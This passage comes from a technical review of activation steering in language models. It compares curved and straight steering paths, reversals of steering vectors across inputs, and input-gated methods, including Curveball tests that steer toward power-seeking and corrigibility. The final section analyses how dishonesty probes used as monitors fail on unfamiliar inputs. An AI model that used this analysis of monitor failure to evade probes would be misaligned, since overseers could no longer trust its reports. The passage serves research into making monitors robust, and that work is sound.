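They also fitted a curve to the model's outputs. Each output is a list of probabilities, one for each day and one for all other tokens together. Taking the square root of each probability turns the list into a point on a sphere of radius 1. The straight-line distance between two points, divided by √2, is the Hellinger distance, which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that do not overlap. Distances along the activation curve were nearly proportional to distances along the output curve, while straight-line distances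 between activations matched the output distances less well.

To steer from one answer to another, the researchers placed 50 points along each path, substituted each point for the model's own activation, and averaged the outputs over 16 prompts. Along the spline, probability moved from Monday to Tuesday, then to Wednesday and Thursday. Along the straight line, it jumped between non-adjacent days, which the researchers call teleportation. Near the middle of the line, unrelated tokens were sometimes more likely than any single answer. Goodfire's *Steering Along Manifolds to Control Neural Networks* has an interactive version of the weekday example, where the straight path also produces words that are not days.

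They measured how far an output p was from natural outputs by

−log Σ √(pᵢqᵢ),

where q is the nearest point on the output curve. The sum is the overlap between the two distributions, so the departure is zero when they are identical. The spline's total departure was lower by a factor of 2.8 on average.

In the last experiment, Wurgaft and colleagues chose 20 distributions along the output curve and searched for activations that would produce them, starting the search from a straight line. The R² in the table measures how closely the resulting path followed the spline, where 1 is a perfect match.

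| Task | Correlation with output distance: curve, straight line | Departure from natural outputs: curve, straight line | R² with the spline: path found from outputs, straight line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 0.99, 0.89 | 0.34, 0.93 | 0.77, 0.42 |
| Months | 0.89, 0.53 | 0.36, 1.09 | 0.75, 0.32 |
| Letters | 0.999, 0.71 | 2.42, 6.95 | 0.78, 0.23 |
| Ages | 0.999, 0.36 | 5.21, 13.49 | 0.47, 0.24 |

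Each departure is a sum over 50 points, according to the paper's appendix, so it looks larger than it is. For weekdays, the average departure per point corresponds to an overlap of 98.2% on the straight path and 99.3% on the spline. For ages, the gap is larger, with overlaps of 76% and 90%. These averages understate the departure in the middle of the straight path because they include its ends, where the departure is small.

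The search from outputs recovered the curve only partly, and least well for ages. The partial match is still good evidence, because the search started on the straight line and did not use the spline. However, the R² is computed only over directions in which the spline extends, so a detour in any other direction would not lower it.

Wurgaft and colleagues found similar results for two-dimensional surfaces. They assigned unrelated words to the squares of a 5 × 5 grid and gave the model a random walk of 2,048 words across it, from which it learned which words are neighbours. Moving along one coordinate of the fitted surface changed only the predicted row, and moving along the other changed only the predicted column. Llama 3.1 70B was less certain on weekday questions with larger numbers, and its activations formed a stack of circles, one for each range of numbers. Moving around one of the first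 three circles changed the predicted day in weekday order while uncertainty stayed at that circle's level.

In another experiment, a small network learned to predict the next frame of a video of a car in a valley. The curve for the car's position nearly closes on itself, so straight-line distance between activations had almost no correlation (0.06) with distance along the output curve, compared with 0.99 for distance along the activation curve. But the "output" here is a set of probabilities calculated from the activation's distance to the average activation for each position, so some agreement is guaranteed. The decoded images are better evidence. They showed the car moving smoothly when steering followed the activation curve, but blurred or in an ambiguous place when it followed the straight line.

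### Why a straight path jumps

The circle alone does not explain the jump from Monday to Thursday. The midpoint of the chord is 0.81R from Tuesday and Wednesday and 0.98R from Monday and Thursday, so one would expect Tuesday and Wednesday to appear, if only faintly.

The linear log-odds at the last layer suggest an explanation. If we ignore normalization, a point halfway between two final activations gives each word a probability proportional to

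√(P₀(y)P₁(y)),

where P₀ and P₁ are the distributions at the two ends. Suppose the model, when its answer is Monday, gives Monday 90%, Tuesday and Sunday 4% each, and the other four days 0.5% each, and that its distribution for Thursday has the same shape. At the halfway point, Monday and Thursday then get 34% each, while Tuesday and Wednesday get only 7% each. Tuesday does badly because the Thursday distribution gives it almost nothing.

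The same formula can explain the words that are not days. If the same unrelated tokens have a combined 5% at both ends, they get about 21% in the middle, because both distributions give them the same probabilities. So teleportation can happen even in a model whose last steps are perfectly linear. Only a few layers remain after layer 28, so this could explain much of the teleportation, though those layers may add other effects.

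This also makes the close match between the two curves less surprising. Goodfire finds it striking because the geometry of activations need not match the geometry of outputs. But Wurgaft and colleagues chose a late layer so that the model would already have computed its answer, and the two geometries are bound to be closely related that near the output.

### Three ways to measure a path

Wurgaft and colleagues describe steering as a search for the shortest path, where the result depends on how one measures length. A metric G assigns a matrix to every activation, and the length of a path π(t) is

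∫ √(π′(t)ᵀ G(π(t)) π′(t)) dt.

The flat metric is the identity matrix, G = I. It gives ordinary length, so the shortest path is a straight line.

The density metric makes movement expensive where natural activations are rare. If p(h) is their density at h, and a and b are positive constants,

G(h) = I / (a p(h) + b).

If the density is even around the weekday circle, the arc from Monday to Thursday has a shorter weighted length than the chord as long as a unit of length off the circle has more than 1.38 times the weight of a unit on it. For neighbouring days, the threshold is 1.03 times.

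Real weekday activations are not spread evenly, though. Gupta and colleagues found seven clusters with little in between, so the arcs between days also cross nearly empty space. As a rough model, suppose each day is a disc of radius 0.23R and a path is penalised in proportion to the distance it travels outside the discs. Going directly from Monday to Thursday then crosses 1.49R of empty space, while going through Tuesday and Wednesday crosses 1.22R. If the discs have a radius below about 0.16R, the direct route has the lower penalty. Wurgaft and colleagues fitted a spline and did not search for the path with the lowest penalty through a measured density, so their experiments do not establish which route is better by that measure.

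The pullback metric measures a step by how much it changes the output:

G(h) = J(h)ᵀ g J(h) + εI.

Here J is the Jacobian of the map from the activation to the output, g measures distance between outputs, and ε is a small positive number. A step that leaves the output unchanged counts as almost no distance.

The choice of metric g strongly affects which path is shortest. If g is the Hellinger metric on all possible output distributions, the shortest path from 100% "Monday" to 100% "Thursday" blends the two directly. This rotates the vector of square-root probabilities by 90 degrees, compared with 270 degrees for a path that passes through 100% "Tuesday" and 100% "Wednesday". A metric that only counts changes in output therefore makes the direct path shorter. Wurgaft and colleagues avoid this by measuring distance along the output curve, which already has the days in order.

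### Learning the metric from outputs

To fit their splines, Wurgaft and colleagues needed the correct answer to each prompt. They also supplied the order of the letters and ages, but could read the order of days and months from the angle in the first two principal components. In *Riemannian-Manifold Steering* (2026), Oozeer, Raval and colleagues tried to do without this information. They trained a small network, the encoder φ, so that the distance between φ(h₁) and φ(h₂) matches the Hellinger distance between the model's outputs for h₁ and h₂. The encoder's Jacobian gives a metric, J_φᵀJ_φ + εI, and an optimizer adjusts 50 points between two centroids to minimize the path's length under this metric.

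The method needs a list of the possible answers, such as the seven days of the week, but not their order or labels for the training prompts. The evaluation still uses labelled centroids as endpoints.

For the days of the week, Oozeer and colleagues also computed the exact pullback metric by differentiating through the remaining layers. The paths from the exact and learned metrics differed by an average of 0.2% of the distance between their endpoints, and the learned metric took about 30 seconds per pair, compared with three minutes for the exact one. However, two paths would also agree this well if both stayed close to the straight line.

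The four tasks were run on the instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 8B. The straight path and the spline end at the same point, so both give the same final probability.

| Task | Departure, straight | Departure, spline | Departure, learned metric | Final probability of target, straight and spline | Final probability of target, learned metric |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 0.101 | 0.101 | 0.009 | 5% | 20% |
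| Months | 0.112 | 0.115 | 0.046 | 13% | 47% |
| Letters | 0.026 | 0.023 | 0.035 | 6% | 7% |
| Ages | 0.188 | 0.208 | 0.531 | 14% | 79% |

The learned metric gave the most natural outputs for weekdays and months and the least natural for letters and ages. On ages, its path passed through only 14% of the ages in between, against 95% for the spline. This is expected from a metric based on Hellinger distance, since the outputs for distant ages barely overlap and a direct blend is the shortest path between them. Weekdays fit this explanation less well, because the learned path passed through 63% of the days in between and the spline only 37%.

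The learned metric's path has a stronger effect on the target, but this could be entirely because it replaces more of the activation. It replaces all 4,096 numbers, whereas the straight path and the spline replace only 64 principal components. When Oozeer and colleagues trained encoders on the 64 components, the resulting paths steered no better than the straight line. They acknowledge that the comparison is uneven and suggest testing straight and spline paths that also replace the whole activation.

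The spline's advantage in naturalness disappears when the straight path and the spline change the same 64 components. This comparison is fairer than Wurgaft and colleagues' original experiment, where the spline changed 64 components and kept the rest of the prompt's activation, but the straight path replaced the whole activation with an average over prompts. Some of the factor of 2.8 may therefore come from losing the prompt's other information.

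Oozeer and colleagues' result is also inconclusive. Both paths ended with a probability of only 5% on the target weekday, and a path's shape can hardly matter if the path has so little effect. With months, letters and ages, the spline still passed through more of the intermediate answers than the straight path did. So the evidence that a curve visits values in the right order is stronger than the evidence that it keeps outputs natural.

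### Curveball steering

Raval, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Curveball Steering*, apply a curved method to behaviours that people actually want to control, such as power-seeking. Their method changes the model's current activation and does not replace it with a point between centroids. It uses kernel PCA, which finds principal components after expanding each activation into a longer list that includes products of its coordinates. The polynomial kernel

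k(x, y) = (x·y + γ)^p, with p = 2 or 3,

gives the dot product of two such lists without writing them out.

For a single number x and p = 2, the list is essentially (x, x²), so the possible lists lie on a parabola. The lists for 0 and 2 are (0, 0) and (2, 4), and their midpoint is (1, 2). No number has that list, and the closest match is x = 1.37. A straight step in the expanded space becomes an uneven or curved step in the original space, and the method can only map it back approximately.

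To steer, Raval and colleagues project the current activation onto 20 kernel components and add α times the direction between the two class averages. They map the result back, then restore the part of the activation that the 20 components could not represent. The same α therefore produces different changes for different starting activations.

The first test of Curveball, which steers along the curve, used artificial data with two classes on patches of a sphere of radius 10/κ in 512 dimensions, where κ sets the curvature. Straight steering worked about as well as Curveball when κ was below 2, but failed badly above about 8. For κ above 10, the points Curveball produced were a third as far from the data as those from straight steering.

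The design of the artificial experiment favours Curveball. Its map back from the kernel space returns a weighted average of training points, so the steered point cannot leave the region they span, however large α is, whereas a straight step can. If the projection to 512 dimensions roughly preserves lengths, the sphere has a radius of 1.25 at κ = 8, while the steps go up to 20. A straight path that stopped at the target class would be a more informative comparison.

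For language models they used a different inverse map, which does not average in this way. For two-option questions, the table gives the largest rise in the probability of choosing the behaviour, in percentage points. For traits in free text, it gives the rise in a judge's score out of 100.

| Behaviour or trait | Llama-3.2-1B, Curveball | Llama-3.2-1B, straight | Phi-3.5-mini, Curveball | Phi-3.5-mini, straight |
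|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power-seeking | 47 | 16 | 14.9 | 2.9 |
| Wealth-seeking | 28 | 15 | 6.7 | 2.3 |
| Self-awareness | 24 | 14 | 25.4 | 0.6 |
| Corrigibility | 17 | 21 | 93.4 | 2.1 |
| Sadness | 19.5 | 15.4 | 100 | 85 |
| Excitement | 37.9 | 41.4 | 90 | 90 |
| Humour | 28.2 | 54.9 | 75 | 85 |
| Rudeness | 26.1 | 85.7 | 100 | 61 |

Curveball did better in 10 of the 16 comparisons and worse in five. It did better on most of the two-option questions, but much worse on humour and rudeness in Llama's free text. In Phi, straight steering worked well on the traits but had almost no effect on any of the two-option questions. Its coefficients for those questions may have been too small. The same value of α also means something different in each space, and the scores measure only how strongly the behaviour appears, not whether the text stays coherent.

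### Stretched coordinates are not curvature

Raval and colleagues attribute Curveball's advantage to curvature in the activations. To measure this curvature, they trained autoencoders, networks that compress each activation into a short code and then reconstruct it. They computed the shortest path between two codes, measuring length in activation space, and divided its length by the straight-line distance between the codes. They take ratios well above 1 as evidence against a flat geometry.

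A ratio other than 1 doesn't necessarily mean the surface is curved, because the two distances are in different units. If the decoder is h = 3z, the surface is flat but the ratio is 3 for every pair of points. If the decoder multiplies one coordinate by 1 and another by 5, the surface is still flat, but the ratio ranges from 1 to 5 depending on the direction between the points. Different ratios for power-seeking and corrigibility could come from autoencoders that happened to scale their codes differently.

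A better measure would divide the length of the path along the surface by the straight-line distance between the same two activations. On a flat surface this ratio is 1 in any coordinates. On the weekday circle it is 1.03 for neighbouring days and 1.38 for Monday and Thursday. The ratio is therefore not much above 1 even for a closed circle, which no straight line can follow.

Other evidence in the paper does not depend on the autoencoders. Raval and colleagues grouped the activations that lacked corrigibility into clusters and computed a separate difference of means for each. The resulting directions differed considerably from the global one and from each other. This supports local directions, but clusters that differ in topic could produce the same pattern without any smooth curve between them.

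When steering Llama towards self-awareness, power-seeking and wealth-seeking, Curveball tended to take larger steps from activations that were further from their matching example of the behaviour, with rank correlations of 0.38 to 0.54. These are the three behaviours where it clearly beat straight steering. For corrigibility the correlation was −0.42, and straight steering did better. This hints that much of the benefit may come from adjusting the size of each step, which straight steering could also do.

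### Curved steps and short straight ones

A curve can also supply a vector to add. Butt, Skierś and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, do this in models that generate images from text. They fit a curve γ through five ordered values of an attribute, such as hair that is straight, slightly wavy, wavy, curly or coily. An encoder e estimates where the current activation x lies along the curve, and steering by α gives

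x + γ(e(x) + α) − γ(e(x)).

The parts of x unrelated to hair stay the same. If γ is a straight line with direction w, the added vector is αw, as in ordinary steering.

With the same training examples, following the curve raised a score for how well the change in the image matched the change in the text, from 0.108 to 0.170. It also lowered the Fréchet inception distance, a measure of how far a set of images is from a reference set, from 47.9 to 28.6. Butt and colleagues point out that images have an advantage over weekdays here, because wavy hair is a real state between straight and curly, and researchers can prompt the model for it directly. It is unknown whether honesty is more like hair or weekdays in this respect. Wurgaft and colleagues list refusal, sycophancy and persuasion as concepts still to test, and note that in their tasks the answer is the concept itself and takes only one token.

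These comparisons leave out a simpler alternative, a path of short straight steps through the centroids in order. Each step is the difference of means between neighbouring values, applied only over the distance for which it was fitted, which is how one would steer if concepts were locally linear. On the weekday circle, this path is never more than 0.10R inside the arc, whereas the straight line from Monday to Thursday is up to 0.78R inside it. Wurgaft and colleagues compared the spline only with a single straight line, so they did not separate the benefit of a smooth curve from the benefit of knowing the centroids and their order. In the ages task, 91 centroids lie along the path, and a spline through points that close together probably differs little from straight segments between them.

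## Directions applied to inputs unlike those they were fitted on

Fitting a path through centroids requires examples near every value along it. In practice, people often fit a direction on one kind of text and use it on another, such as applying a truthfulness vector fitted on trivia questions while the model does arithmetic. Steering with a large coefficient pushes an ordinary activation far from natural ones. The activation for an unusual input is already far from the fitting data before steering, so even a tiny step may move it in the wrong direction.

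### How much effect a turned tangent leaves

Suppose the activations for a concept follow a curve, and a steering vector v points along the tangent where researchers fitted it. At a new input, the tangent T, scaled to length 1, makes an angle φ with v. A small step αv then moves the activation along the curve by

αv·T = α‖v‖cos φ.

The vector keeps 87% of its effect when the tangent has turned 30 degrees, half at 60 degrees and none at 90. Past 90 degrees, the effect reverses. On the idealized weekday circle, Monday's tangent has 62% of its effect at Tuesday, −22% at Wednesday and −90% at Thursday. The negative values mean that a step meant to make the day later makes it earlier.

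The formula assumes that the concept's value changes only with movement along the curve. More generally, the result depends on the angle between v and the concept's gradient at the new input. A reversal means that this angle exceeds 90 degrees, but the gradient can change direction for reasons other than curvature.

### Reversals on familiar questions

In *Analyzing the Generalization and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024) tested steering vectors under four kinds of change to the system and user prompts. The vectors carried over "reasonably well but not perfectly". Behaviours that were easy to steer with the original prompts tended to stay easy with the new ones, and the vectors carried over better when the model already behaved similarly under both prompts. How well steering worked depended mostly on the dataset.

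Steering also fails on inputs much like the training data. In *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025) used two-option questions to test steering Llama 2 7B Chat towards 36 behaviours. They computed each steering vector as a difference of means from 250 questions and tested it on 500 others from the same dataset. Steering raised the log-odds of the intended answer on average, but lowered them for about a third of the questions, a share that ranged from 3% to 50% between datasets. If the effects are normally distributed and a third of them are negative, the mean effect is only 0.43 standard deviations above zero.

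Two measurements on the training data predicted which behaviours would be easier to steer. One was how closely the difference between the two activations in each pair aligned with the steering vector. The other was how well the positive and negative activations separated along that vector, relative to their spread.

Braun (2026) gives fuller results in a thesis, *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, and also compares the lengths of the individual differences Δᵢ with that of the steering vector v. The differences were about twice as long as v for the most steerable behaviours and more than four times as long for the least steerable. These ratios give a rough estimate of the angles. Since v is the mean of the differences, the average of Δᵢ·v is ‖v‖². If the differences all have about the same length ‖Δ‖, their average cosine similarity to v is ‖v‖/‖Δ‖. This is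 below 0.25 for the least steerable behaviours and about 0.5 for the most steerable, where a typical difference is still about 60 degrees from v.

Braun concludes that a single direction poorly approximates representations that are often non-linear. That may be true, but the experiments do not measure curvature. Much of each difference may come from the wording of the question and not affect the behaviour, in which case v could work equally well everywhere despite the large angles. Braun also notes that agreement is only correlated with reliability. Consistent with this caution, adding instructions or worked examples to the training prompts made the differences agree much more but did not make steering more reliable.

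Some reversals may have a simpler cause. Braun reports that Tan and colleagues attributed much of the variation between questions to a bias towards particular answer tokens. Suppose a vector raises the log-odds of the behaviour by 0.5 and the log-odds of answering "A" by 1. When "A" is the answer that shows the behaviour, its log-odds rise by 1.5, but when "B" is, its log-odds fall by 0.5. Half of the questions could then reverse even though the behaviour has a straight direction.

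### Different vectors that work equally well

The seven types of training prompt also test the cosine argument. For the same behaviour, they produced vectors with cosine similarities between 0.07 and 0.86, yet Braun and colleagues found that no type was clearly better than the others. A low similarity between two vectors does not mean that either will fail. Two vectors with a similarity of 0.07 are 86 degrees apart, but each can be 43 degrees from the same gradient, on opposite sides of it, and each then keeps 73% of the best possible effect.

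Behaviours that were hard to steer with one type of prompt were usually hard to steer with the others too. Effects on individual questions were less consistent, and the effects of vectors from prompts with five worked examples were often negatively correlated with those of other vectors. So whether the steering effect reverses on a question depends on the vector as well as the question.

### Straight directions that overlap

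Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering*, explain the variation without curves. They assume that every concept has a fixed direction, but that a model has more concepts than dimensions, so the directions cannot all be perpendicular. If r is the activation for an input and r_c the activation for a fluent output that expresses the target concept, the difference is a sum of concept directions aᵢ in various amounts:

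v_d = r_c − r = Σ αᵢaᵢ.

This difference is the axis of an imaginary cylinder around the input. Each term in the sum has a part along the axis and a part perpendicular to it, and the perpendicular parts cancel because the sum lies along the axis. Gao and colleagues then take a plane perpendicular to the axis, spanned by the target concept's perpendicular part and the main direction of the other concepts' perpendicular parts.

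A steering vector fitted on other inputs rarely points exactly along this axis. The part of the vector perpendicular to the axis has an angle within the plane, called its phase. In some sectors of the plane, the target concept contributes more to this perpendicular part than all the other concepts together, and steering works easily. In the other sectors, the other concepts dominate and delay or suppress the target.

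The difference v_d does not determine where these sectors are, because different mixtures of concepts can produce the same difference. For example, if three concept vectors a₁, a₂ and a₃ have equal length and lie 120 degrees apart in a plane, they sum to zero, so a₁ equals 2a₁ + a₂ + a₃. The same vector can therefore come from a change in one concept or in all three.

However, overlap alone does not make the effect depend on the input. Adding a given vector changes a fixed linear probe's reading by the same amount on every input, whatever other concepts the vector contains. If the same change succeeds on one input and fails on another, something non-linear must be responsible, possibly just a threshold that some inputs start closer to.

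### Tests over 100 concepts

Gao and colleagues tested the hypothesis on 100 concepts from text, code and mathematics, mainly in Gemma 2B and Llama 2 7B. They first shrank the part of each steering vector perpendicular to the input's own axis. The concept then appeared only at higher coefficients, and the text stayed coherent for longer. The hypothesis predicts both effects, but they would also be expected because shrinking part of a vector makes the whole vector shorter.

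They also predicted that, after adjusting for length, the effect should vary with the angle θ between v and v_d as

sinᵐθ cosⁿθ,

where m and n are positive constants. The fit was best at one particular value of m + n, as they expected. But the formula gives no effect at θ = 0, whereas the hypothesis treats a push exactly along the axis as ideal, so it cannot hold at small angles.

In the most informative test, Gao and colleagues recorded the steering coefficient at which each concept first appeared in the output, then compared pairs of inputs. Inputs with similar differences v_d did not have more similar coefficients (correlation −0.034), and the result was much the same in Qwen2.5-14B. This fits their claim that v_d does not determine the sector. It also counts against a simple version of the cosine argument, in which v_d is the local direction and inputs with similar local directions should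 respond alike. But this coefficient also depends on how likely the concept was before steering, which could hide a real relationship.

In a separate experiment on Gemma, Gao and colleagues optimized steering vectors of 20 lengths for each input and used three principal components of these vectors as the axis and the plane. The components captured 95% of the variance, partly because every optimization started from a multiple of v_d. The average loss varied by 6.05 along the axis but only 0.51 between phases. With random directions, the figures were 1.59 and 0.07. The phase has some effect, but on average much less than moving along the axis. Gao and colleagues describe the hypothesis as a conceptual framework that researchers cannot verify directly.

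An experiment could distinguish overlap from curvature by changing one thing at a time and measuring how a small step affects the log-odds. If a concept lies on a curve, its best direction should turn gradually as its value changes, and a vector fitted near the new value should restore the step's effect. If overlap is the cause, changing the other concepts in the prompt should matter even when the target concept's value is fixed. The low similarity between gradients in *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment* rules out a single fixed linear reading in the models tested there, but does not show which of these changes turns the gradient.

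### A method that turns itself off

Dalili, Narayanan and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Optimal Bridge for Riemannian Activation Steering*, compute a separate direction for each input and reduce the steering when an input is unlike the contrast data. Their method, COBRAS, first scales all activations to length 1. It then fits a Schrödinger bridge, which is the random motion closest to ordinary diffusion that carries the undesired activations to the desired ones. At an activation x, the steering direction is

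v(x) = Σ wᵢ⁺ log_x(hᵢ⁺) − Σ wⱼ⁻ log_x(hⱼ⁻).

Here log_x(h) is the tangent vector at x that points along the great circle towards h, with a length equal to the distance from x to h. The activation moves towards the desired examples hᵢ⁺ and away from the undesired examples hⱼ⁻. The weights depend on the bridge and on how close each example is to x. The method usually takes ten short steps, recomputing the direction each time, and steers less if the activation already points towards the desired behaviour.

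The direction is less local than the formula suggests. The closeness factor for an example at distance D is exp(−D²/2b), and Dalili and colleagues set b to the square of the largest distance from x to any example in the same group, so the nearest example's factor is at most 1.65 times the farthest's. Weighting all examples equally lowered the TruthfulQA score only from 63.6% to 62.9%, so most of the benefit must come from something other than favoring nearby examples.

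A separate gate decides whether to steer at all. It scores how well the contrast data cover the prompt's last activation, then finds the fraction r of reference prompts with better coverage. It multiplies the steering strength by

min(1, (1 − r)/(1 − p)),

where p is a setting. With p = 0.7, a prompt with less coverage than 85% of the reference prompts gets half the steering, and one with less coverage than all of them gets none.

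Dalili and colleagues fitted several methods on TruthfulQA in Llama 3.1 8B, then tested them on MMLU and GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The TruthfulQA column gives the percentage of answers that were both true and informative. The neighbour gate is simpler, uses distance to the undesired examples, and works with any steering method.

| Method | Gate | TruthfulQA | MMLU | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
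| No steering | – | 43.0 | 61.6 | 48.7 |
| Contrastive Activation Addition | None | 61.0 | 59.8 | 15.8 |
| Contrastive Activation Addition | Neighbour | 58.6 | 61.6 | 48.9 |
| Spherical Steering | None | 63.5 | 45.5 | 1.0 |
| Spherical Steering | Neighbour | 61.7 | 61.6 | 47.3 |
| COBRAS | None | 68.1 | 48.5 | 1.3 |
| COBRAS | Its own (p = 0.8) | 64.8 | 61.6 | 48.6 |

Without its gate, COBRAS, which adapts the direction to each input, did far worse on GSM8K than the fixed vector, perhaps because it steered more strongly. With the gate at p = 0.7, it kept only 7% of the steering strength on GSM8K and almost none on MMLU. The gated method therefore preserves accuracy on these tasks by hardly steering, and the results do not show that its directions are valid there.

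The gate also depends on recognizing unfamiliar prompts. A random GSM8K prompt got a higher unfamiliarity score than a random TruthfulQA prompt 98% of the time, but the figure was only 84% for ordinary factual questions from Natural Questions. Dalili and colleagues point out that the mathematics prompts also had a different format, which may have made them easier to recognize. With a more permissive setting of p = 0.9, accuracy on Natural Questions dropped from 67.1% to 60.3%.

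### Probes and monitors outside their training data

The cosine argument also applies to probes. If a probe w is aligned with a concept's tangent at one point, its response to the same change elsewhere shrinks by a factor of cos φ, where φ is the angle between the two tangents. A new kind of input can also shift the average activation by a vector m. This adds w·m to every probe score even if the concept has not changed, which can move scores across the probe's threshold. Steering with a fixed vector avoids this second problem because it doesn't use a threshold.

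For example, suppose a dishonesty probe gives honest answers an average score of −2 and dishonest answers an average of 2, and a monitor flags any answer that scores above zero.

| Change on the new inputs | Honest answers | Dishonest answers | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | −2 | 2 | Correct |
| All scores shift by 3 | 1 | 5 | Flags everything |
| Direction turns by 60° | −1 | 1 | Correct, with half the margin |
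| Direction turns by 120° | 1 | −1 | Flags the honest answers |

A few labelled examples of the new kind can show which case applies. If the probe still scores dishonest answers higher than honest ones, a new threshold is enough. If the scores are in random or reversed order, the probe needs a new direction.

High accuracy on the training data is no substitute for testing a direction on different inputs. Braun found that trained classifiers separated the positive and negative activations with little overlap, even for behaviours that were hard to steer, but the test used the same 1,000 activations as the training. In 4,096 dimensions, a flat boundary can almost always separate 1,000 points, whatever their labels.

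A monitor could use a familiarity score like the one in COBRAS to detect unfamiliar inputs. A steering method can leave those inputs alone, but a monitor would have to pass them to a person or another test so that they don't go unchecked. A familiarity score would not catch every failure, since the reversals that Braun and colleagues found were on questions from the same datasets as the training examples. Comparing several probes could help if researchers look at the probes' scores on new inputs and not just the angles between the probes.
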